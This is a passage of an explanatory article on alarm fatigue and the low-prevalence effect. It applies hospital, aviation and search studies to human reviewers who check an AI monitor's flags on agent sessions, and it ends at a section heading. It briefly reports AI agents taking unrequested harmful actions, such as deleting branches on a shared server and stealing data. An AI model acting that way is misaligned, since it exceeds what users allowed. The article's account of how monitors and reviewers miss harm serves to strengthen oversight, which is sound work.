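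The students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the experiment, those whose alarms were correct 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, and those whose alarms were correct 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. On average, students in the lower groups seemed to match their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were correct, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all. Those who responded to some usually responded to more than matching would predict.

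The 16 students who ignored almost every alarm had a good reason. Students gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. At 10% precision, ignoring every alarm is right 90% of the time, and no other strategy does better without further information. It also leaves more time for the ordering task, which also earned points. Manzey and colleagues therefore call this kind of cry-wolf effect unsafe but rational, provided a missed fault isn't far worse than a false alarm.

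An earlier experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) suggests that people slow down before they stop responding. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were correct, but became clearly slower when only 25% were.

### What changes when people can check

A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript can look at the evidence, which the students in the first experiment couldn't do. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let another 80 students inspect containers. The inspections were always accurate, but each took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't work on the orders.

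The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Among the 32 students whose alarms were correct 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block. Most checked nearly every alarm, even though most of those alarms turned out to be false. Students in the 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were correct 70% of the time. The 70% group did worse because they acted on many alarms without checking.

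The students evidently treated the two kinds of mistake differently, although both counted equally in the scoring. Many in the 90% group accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm, but almost nobody in the 10% group accepted a 10% risk of ignoring a real fault. This caution lowered their scores on their other task. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

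The third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth added another task, and the students' workload did affect how they handled alarms. Manzey and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

These results are encouraging for human review of alarms, but reviewing an AI agent's session takes much longer than 14 seconds. The students also worked for less than an hour and knew that a fault would turn up fairly soon. In every group, at least one in ten alarms was correct, whereas fewer than one in a hundred would be correct at the company's original setting.

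### Compliance and reliance

False alarms might also change what people do when no alarm sounds. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, from reliance, the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. A reviewer of AI agents complies by opening flagged sessions and relies on the monitor by leaving the others alone.

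In theory, compliance and reliance are independent, a view Joachim Meyer set out in the early 2000s. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often silence is correct. When harm is rare, a reviewer can have good reason to doubt any single alarm but almost no reason to doubt that an unflagged session is harmless. At the company's strict setting, about 97% of alarms are wrong, but only 4 of the 99,824 unflagged sessions are harmful.

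In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people keep the two separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range. The system failed in half of the 80 test trials, and most students had an automatic aid that called out when it detected a failure.

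One group of students had a perfect aid, one had an aid that raised false alarms, and one had an aid that missed failures. Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Average response time | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
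| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues think the students were slow because they looked at the gauge again before pressing the key. They agreed with 93% of the aid's correct alerts, but they still agreed with 35% of its false ones. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid or the miss-prone one.

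The miss-prone aid did less damage. When it raised an alarm, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. When it missed a failure, they noticed the failure themselves about 95% of the time. However, their joystick control was poorer because they had to keep watching the gauge.

The false-alarm group also had poorer joystick control, even before any alert had sounded in a trial. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, but they kept checking it. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so people conclude that the whole system is unreliable and stop distinguishing between false alarms and misses.

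If reviewers of AI agents reacted the same way, false alarms would make them suspicious of unflagged sessions too. That would sometimes be useful, because somebody needs to read a sample of those sessions. But the experiment had only seven or eight students in each group, and the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, far more often than a monitor of rare events would.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same spillover from false alarms to trust in silence. In their first experiment, every student in the three groups with the most reliable silences trusted them, however many false alarms there were. Misses had a stronger effect. When students could check containers, they inspected many more unflagged ones as the chance that a silence was correct fell from 98% to 93%.

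### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and trigger an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for the 461 adults treated in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

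Four nurses with doctorates judged 12,671 alarms for arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms, by comparing several recordings of the heart with other signals such as blood pressure. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. A patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

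Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded to them, but they describe a case that got hospitals' attention. In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

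### Timing nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and only 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

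The researchers then looked at alarms that went off for potentially serious problems when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. They got the modelled times by fitting a statistical model to the data.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median |
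|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The modelled times rise steadily, as expected with alarm fatigue. The observed ward times are less regular. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half the alarms within 8.3 minutes, the shortest median on the ward, but took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them. That row contains only 58 alarms, so a few patients could have had a large effect on it.

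Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for differences between patients or nurses. This is a serious weakness because a child whose monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours differs from other patients. The nurse may have already visited several times and found a loose sensor on a healthy child. Slower visits after that might reflect what the nurse knows about this patient rather than general weariness with alarms.

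### A larger study with a different result

The same team later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours, and this time adjusted for other influences on response time. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50 (about 0.4%) were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes and, unlike in 2015, did not vary with the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

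Other factors did make a difference:

| Factor | Faster response (median) | Slower response (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal arrhythmia: 1.2 min | Other conditions: 10.4 min |
| Patient's earlier alarms | One needed intervention: 5.5 min | None did: 10.7 min |
| Patient's medical team | Complex care: 5.3 min | Other: 11.1 min |
| Family in the room | Absent: 6.3 min | Present: 11.7 min |
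| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 min | More than two: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |

The first four rows seem to show sensible prioritizing. Nurses responded faster to the alarms and patients most likely to be in danger, and more slowly when a parent was there who could call for help. The number of patients has more to do with workload. Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, possibly from ordinary tiredness.

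Experienced nurses who have heard thousands of pointless alarms may have become less sensitive to them, or may have learned which ones can wait. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) favours the first explanation and reports slower responses among nurses with "chronic alarm fatigue". Comparing one two-hour period with another can't rule out chronic fatigue. All the nurses worked on a unit where almost no alarm mattered, so even the quietest two hours came after a long history of false alarms.

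### Are slow responses a sign of fatigue?

If nurses have become insensitive to alarms, they should be slow to answer even important ones, but if they are sorting alarms by likely importance, they should answer those quickly. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. Christopher Bonafide, who led the research, took this as a sign that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important.

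This is the strongest evidence that a slow average response time can hide good judgment. Someone who saw only the 10.4-minute figure would conclude that the children were in danger. If nurses had answered alarms in random order, they would have taken about as long to respond to actionable alarms as to the rest.

In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses and recorded their reasoning for 207 alarm responses. For 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, the nurses decided without further assessment not to respond. They usually gave a reassuring reason, such as that the medical team was already with the patient. They thought treatment was necessary in only 14 of the 207 cases.

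Waiting to respond to an alarm can be reasonable even for a nurse who knows nothing about the patient, because many alarms soon stop. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reported 565,413 alarms on a newborn unit in Kenya, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who ran to every alarm would often arrive after the reading had returned to normal.

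The Philadelphia result is uncertain, however, partly because it rests on only 50 alarms. Even if nurses had answered all 50 promptly, the true share of slow responses to such alarms could be as high as 6%. The way the researchers classified alarms may also matter. If they used the same definition as in 2015, an alarm usually counted as actionable because someone came and intervened. When a child's oxygen level dropped and recovered before anyone arrived, the reviewers might have classed the alarm as nonactionable, although a faster nurse would have treated the child. The definition also includes alarms that should have led to treatment, which reduces this problem but depends on reviewers' judgment of a video.

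The 2010 death is also consistent with nurses sorting alarms well on average. A nurse who sorts well will still be slow to reach an emergency that looks like earlier harmless alarms, and with 99.6% of alarms nonactionable, there are many harmless patterns it could resemble.

### Newer evidence from hospitals

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured responses to 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. They took longer when there were more alarms, but only slightly longer for high-severity ones. An extra second of delay was associated with 128 more alarms an hour for high-severity alarms and about 5 more an hour for low-severity ones.

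The two busier departments had an alarm about every 30 seconds. If response time rises linearly with the alarm rate, doubling that rate would add roughly one second to the typical response time for serious alarms and 25 seconds for minor ones. Staff seem to prioritize the alarms that the machine marks as urgent and let the others wait. But an hour with more alarms probably also has more patients, so workload may explain the delay just as well as fatigue. Staff may also have confirmed alarms on the monitor without examining the patient.

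Most other research on alarm fatigue relies on how nurses say they feel. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies regardless of their quality. Nurses reported headaches, stress and indifference to repeated alarms, and in one study 93% said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These complaints matter in their own right, but they are weak evidence about how quickly nurses reach a patient in danger.

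Questionnaires designed to measure alarm fatigue can also measure how well a ward manages its alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a Munich hospital, who scored 49% of the maximum on average. Four of the questionnaire's nine questions are about how the ward manages alarms, such as whether staff regularly receive updated instructions. A ward with poor procedures would get a higher fatigue score even if its nurses responded to every emergency immediately.

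Direct observation can depend on assumptions about which responses to an alarm are correct. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers rated 38.9% of intensive-care nurses' responses as effective before the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, and 46.9% afterwards. The observers counted ignoring or silencing an alarm without investigating as ineffective, so a nurse who correctly recognised a false alarm and carried on with other work would have lowered the score.

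### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control allows a more direct test, because radar records show what happened after each alert. Software warns controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) notes that some aircraft collisions have been partly attributed to the cry-wolf effect.

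In the conference version of the work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens and colleagues examined 497 alerts from five control centres. They used radar tracks to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. They did not find that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more true ones or responded later, as would be expected if controllers had been learning to distrust the system. They also found no increase in the number of aircraft that came too close.

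Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the radar themselves, so most alerts were for conflicts they had already seen. This resembles the experiment in which students could inspect the containers. People with another source of information can check whether an alarm is right, so they don't need to decide how far to trust it.

A count of ignored alerts can mislead. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. But many of the alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already redirected an aircraft has no reason to do so again.

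In the 2009 American study, however, slightly more than half of the alerts were true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. The American findings don't show whether controllers would still react in time when true alerts are that rare, and people who monitor AI agents are much closer to that situation.

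### Security analysts

Analysts who watch company networks for intruders, the job Axelsson had in mind, may be the nearest equivalent to those people. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The analysts confirmed that most alarms needed no action, but they attributed many of these to what the researchers call benign triggers. Here the software correctly detects the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, an administrator may run an unusual program as part of the job.

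Analysts need to know their organisation to recognise when something harmless has set off an alarm, just as nurses need to know their patients. That knowledge lets them dismiss alarms quickly, and experienced staff keep much of it in their heads. But the study is based on analysts' descriptions of their work, with no measurements of how quickly they responded or how many real attacks they dismissed. Axelsson's claim that people stop taking alarms seriously when most are false therefore still lacks a good test in computer security.

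### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

It is rational to ignore an alarm when the effort of checking it outweighs the expected harm the check would prevent, which is the same trade-off behind OpenAI's code reviewer. At the invented company's original setting, where 0.9% of alarms are correct and a review takes 20 minutes, checking an alarm is worthwhile if catching a harmful session saves the equivalent of more than about 37 hours of work. Preventing the theft of a customer database would easily save that much, while stopping an agent from deleting a few temporary files would not. At the strict setting, where 3.4% of alarms are correct, the threshold falls to about 10 hours.

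The company may want its staff to read every alarm they have time for, even when more than 99% are false, but a reviewer's incentives can be different. With 10 reviewers at the original setting, each would open 18 alarms a day and see a harmful session about once every six days. If a manager counts the cases each reviewer closes, and nobody discovers the harmful ones they wrongly dismiss, reviewers who dismiss alarms quickly will appear to be doing good work.

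Whether people learn to sort alarms well may also depend on feedback. The students in the chemical plant heard a buzzer after each wrong decision during practice, and a nurse who ignores an alarm will usually see the patient again within the hour. But reviewers who clear an agent's session may never find out that it was harmful, so they have little chance to learn which alarms were safe to ignore.

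## How often reviewers miss harmful cases they are shown

A reviewer can open a harmful session, read it and clear it. So far the running example has counted only how many harmful sessions reach a reviewer. How many the company catches also depends on the reviewers' hit rate, which is the share of the harmful cases shown to them that they recognise as harmful:

catch rate = true positive rate × share of alarms reviewed × reviewers' hit rate.

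At the strict setting, the invented company's monitor flags 60% of harmful sessions, and its reviewers have time to check every alarm. If reviewers recognize 70% of the harmful sessions they see, the catch rate is 0.6 × 1 × 0.7, or 42%. Six of the day's 10 harmful sessions reach a reviewer, and reviewers catch 4.2 of them on average. At the original setting, they have time for only 18% of the alarms and would catch about one harmful session a day.

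Raising the hit rate can help as much as hiring many more reviewers. If the company doubled its team to 20, reviewers would see 6.7 harmful sessions a day instead of 6 and catch 4.7 of them. The original 10 reviewers would catch 4.8 if they raised their hit rate to 80%.

### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking straight at it and have as much time as they want. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that roughly imitated X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found it in searches for letters, road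 hazards, prohibited items in baggage, and signs of cancer in mammograms and photographs of skin.

The usual explanation is that people change how much evidence they need before they report something. Suppose a reviewer notices a pattern that is 20 times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one. If half of all sessions were harmful, a session with this pattern would have a 95% chance of being harmful. Among alarms at the company's strict setting, where 3.4% are correct, the chance is only 41%. A reviewer who reports any session that is more likely than not to be harmful would report this one in the first case and clear it in the second.

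Signal detection theory calls this threshold the criterion, and separates it from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell harmful from harmless cases at all. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets and wrongly reported 2% of empty displays when half the displays had a target. When only a tenth did, they found 40% and wrongly reported 0.4%. Those averages give a d′ of about 2.3 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. The searchers could tell targets from empty displays about as well as before, but they had raised their criterion by roughly half a standard deviation.

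After seeing many empty images, people may also become quicker to decide that nothing is there. A reviewer who does this with a long transcript may stop before reaching the message in which the agent steals the data.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect by the standards of psychology, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data for the analysis.

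For a reviewer who reads only alarms, the frequency of harmful cases equals the monitor's precision. At the company's strict setting, 3.4% of the sessions reviewers see would be harmful, and at its original setting, 0.9% would be. The strict setting is close to most of the low-frequency conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, which had targets in 2% to 5% of images. False alarms therefore take up reviewers' time and probably also make them more likely to dismiss true alarms.

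It is uncertain how strongly this applies to transcripts, partly because feedback affects the size of the shift. The shift was considerably larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In some of the studies that Caruso and colleagues cite, the effect disappeared without feedback. In tasks where people sort items into categories, it could reverse, with people applying a category more broadly as clear examples became rare. Reviewers of AI agents seldom learn whether they were right, and deciding whether an agent's behaviour counts as misconduct is partly a sorting task, so some reviewers may respond to a month with few clear cases by reporting trivial things.

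### Cancers that radiologists missed at work

Radiologists, who seldom get immediate feedback in their daily work, miss cancers when few patients have them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an added case. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

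| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. Trained readers could clearly see these seven, so training people to recognise such cancers would not have helped much.

Besides the difference in how often cancer appeared, a radiologist in the laboratory could report a doubtful case without sending anyone for further tests. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the worse performance in the clinic, because the radiologists thought they were judging real patients there. The change in criterion may not fully explain it either. The percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, which suggests that the radiologists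 also became somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

People can miss rare kinds of target even when targets in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If most of a monitor's true alarms are about agents deleting files without permission, its reviewers may become good at spotting those deletions but still miss a data theft that happens only once that year.

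### Remedies that did not work

Telling people about the effect does little. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real*, Wolfe says that research subjects who hear about the danger will "say 'yes, yes, yes' and then miss it."

Attempts to make people search more carefully have also had little success. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed: using eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at, splitting the image into two halves, and making people wait before answering. Letting people correct their last answer helps in easy searches, where they often press the "nothing there" button out of habit, but not in difficult ones.

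In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people searched more accurately when a camera was filming them, whether targets were rare or common. Filming did not remove the extra misses caused by rarity, but it would still help a company that wants a higher hit rate.

The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to point to the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. This instruction produces a candidate in every image, even those with no target. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. A monitoring team could ask a reviewer to pick the most suspicious session out of ten, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was harmful.

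### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The most direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents comes from permission prompts, in which a programming agent asks its user to approve a command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one, and a research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

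Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which decides in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance did not change with session length.

A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, so a blocking rate needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate. Anthropic's other figures suggest that the automated check didn't outperform the testers by refusing more. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts, whereas the check refused 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's earlier test. But the two figures come from different users and different mixes of commands, and people also reject commands that are safe but unhelpful.

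Anthropic, which had reported a 93% approval rate in March, treats the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. The rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to read prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

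The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. These percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions, because only flagged ones were included.

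The experiment has a stronger design, but it probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no code or customers to lose, and they may have wanted to finish the task and get paid. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline over a session. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The gap between 14% and 89% is too wide for these problems to reverse the result for routine prompts. But Anthropic had warned in March that the check was no replacement for careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences, and it still advises users to review such changes themselves.

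Permission prompts also differ from the alarms in a review queue. A prompt interrupts someone who is doing something else, and approving it is the quickest way back to work. A reviewer opens an alarm to look for harm and knows that a monitor found the case suspicious. There is little reason to expect dedicated reviewers to have a hit rate as low as 13.6%, at which the invented company would catch 0.8 harmful sessions a day instead of 4.2. The study is better evidence against saving on reviewers by asking users to approve their own agents' actions.

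### Planting known cases

Airports use threat image projection to measure how often screeners miss threats. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. It also records each planted threat that the screener misses.

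Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

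Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. They found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images by that formula, and 0.9 would take about 390.

The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Planted images can therefore be a useful measure even when they are imperfect. Screeners at another airport thought about a third of the planted images they saw looked unrealistic.

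The invented company could plant synthetic attacks in its review queue in the same way. It can't calculate a hit rate from real alarms, because it never learns about the harmful sessions that its reviewers cleared. With planted cases, the hit rate is the number found divided by the number planted. The strict setting leaves 4 of the 180 daily reviews unused, enough to plant 100 cases in 25 working days. If reviewers found 70 of them, the team's true hit rate on such cases would probably be between 60% and 78%. Scoring each reviewer on 100 cases would take 250 working days. Planting cases would also use up the spare reviews, so real alarms would wait longer on busy days.

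If the company instead planted the attacks among its agents' sessions before the monitor reads them, it could measure the combined catch rate of the monitor and reviewers. Of 100 planted attacks, the monitor should flag 60 and reviewers should recognise 42 of those. The company would know that the monitor had missed 40 and reviewers had cleared 18, and could decide which to improve.

### Whether planted cases improve detection

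Planted cases make targets more common, so they might also counteract the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In some blocks, they added displays that always contained a target and revealed its location after the student answered. In two later experiments with two possible targets, the hit rate on the other displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other, with no increase in false alarms.

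The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students were looking for both Ts and Os but every planted display contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often. Without feedback, students improved only at finding the letter planted more often, but with feedback they improved at finding both.

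A company that planted only password thefts might therefore make its reviewers better at finding password thefts and nothing else. Becker and colleagues also planted cases in between a sixth and a quarter of all displays, far more than an airport does. At the invented company, 4 planted cases a day would raise the share of harmful sessions in the queue only from 3.4% to 5.6%, so any gain in detection would probably be smaller than in their study.

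Another approach is to show people a short burst of frequent targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which targets appeared in 2% of baggage images. Ten blocks of 40 images, half with a target and all with feedback, lowered the miss rate for rare targets to the rate for common ones. The searchers also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses can be worthwhile in monitoring, because a colleague has to recheck a harmless session that a reviewer wrongly reports, but nobody rechecks a data theft that the reviewer clears.

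### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each have a hit rate of 70% and the company acts if either reports a session. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a harmful session 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so their joint hit rate is 91%.

However, a second reading takes up review time, so with 180 reviews a day the company could have only 90 alarms read twice. Based on the settings in the earlier table, a threshold strict enough to produce 90 alarms would flag about 4.6 harmful sessions. The pairs would catch about 4.2 of them, the same number that single reviewers catch from 176 alarms. Double review would be worthwhile only if the company had reviewers to spare or the single hit rate was well below 70%.

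A second review would catch less if reviewers tend to miss the same things, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher usually missed what the first had missed. But Wolfe et al. (2024) found that most errors in a letter search were random, so a second look could catch many of them. The radiologists' results also suggest that a second look could help, since all six laboratory readers found nearly half of the cancers missed in the clinic. However, a second reader in the clinic would also expect patients to be healthy, and so might miss the same cancers as the first.

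Anthropic's testers and its automated check tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked and approved the other 800. They blocked only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Chen and Howe compared double review with planted cases at an equal workload. Under double review, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as in breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria. Under the alternative, one person searched each image and the time saved went to images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets with the planted cases but also raised more false alarms, and neither of two experiments showed a clear improvement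 in telling images with a target from those without. Each experiment had only 14 initial searchers, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Chen and Howe advised against a trial in hospitals.

Double review takes less work if it covers only some cases. Tencent rechecks only the alarms that first reviewers dismiss. This saves work when they dismiss few alarms, but the invented company would have to reread nearly its whole queue. The company could instead reserve second readings for sessions with the highest scores or the most serious possible harm.

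### Shorter shifts and larger decisions

Airports also rotate their staff. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, cites a study of planted images in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the rate fell faster as the shift went on.

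This is hard to translate into a schedule for reading transcripts, because an airport screener judges many bags in the 20 minutes it takes to read one session. The drop among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, suggests that the number of similar decisions in a row may matter as well as the time. Planted cases would let a company see when its reviewers start to miss more, and set shift lengths accordingly.

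Companies can also ask people to make fewer decisions about larger pieces of work. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Evidently they read plans before answering. But they may make most of these rejections because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that people are better at noticing danger in a plan.

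The prevalence effect is another reason to expect that having each decision cover more actions would help. If one action in 5,000 is harmful and a person judges each action separately, 0.02% of their decisions involve a harmful action. If they judge batches of 50, about 1% do. But each batch takes longer to read, and a harmful action is easier to overlook among 49 others.

A plan also leaves out details that the agent decides later. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have looked harmless.

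## Filtering alarms with a second AI model

A company that is short of reviewers can have a second AI model read the alarms before people do. The monitor can then stay cheap to run and flag anything that might be harmful, while the second model spends longer on each flagged case and dismisses most of them. Such filters already remove false warnings from code checkers, though they also discard some warnings about real bugs.

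### How the error rates combine

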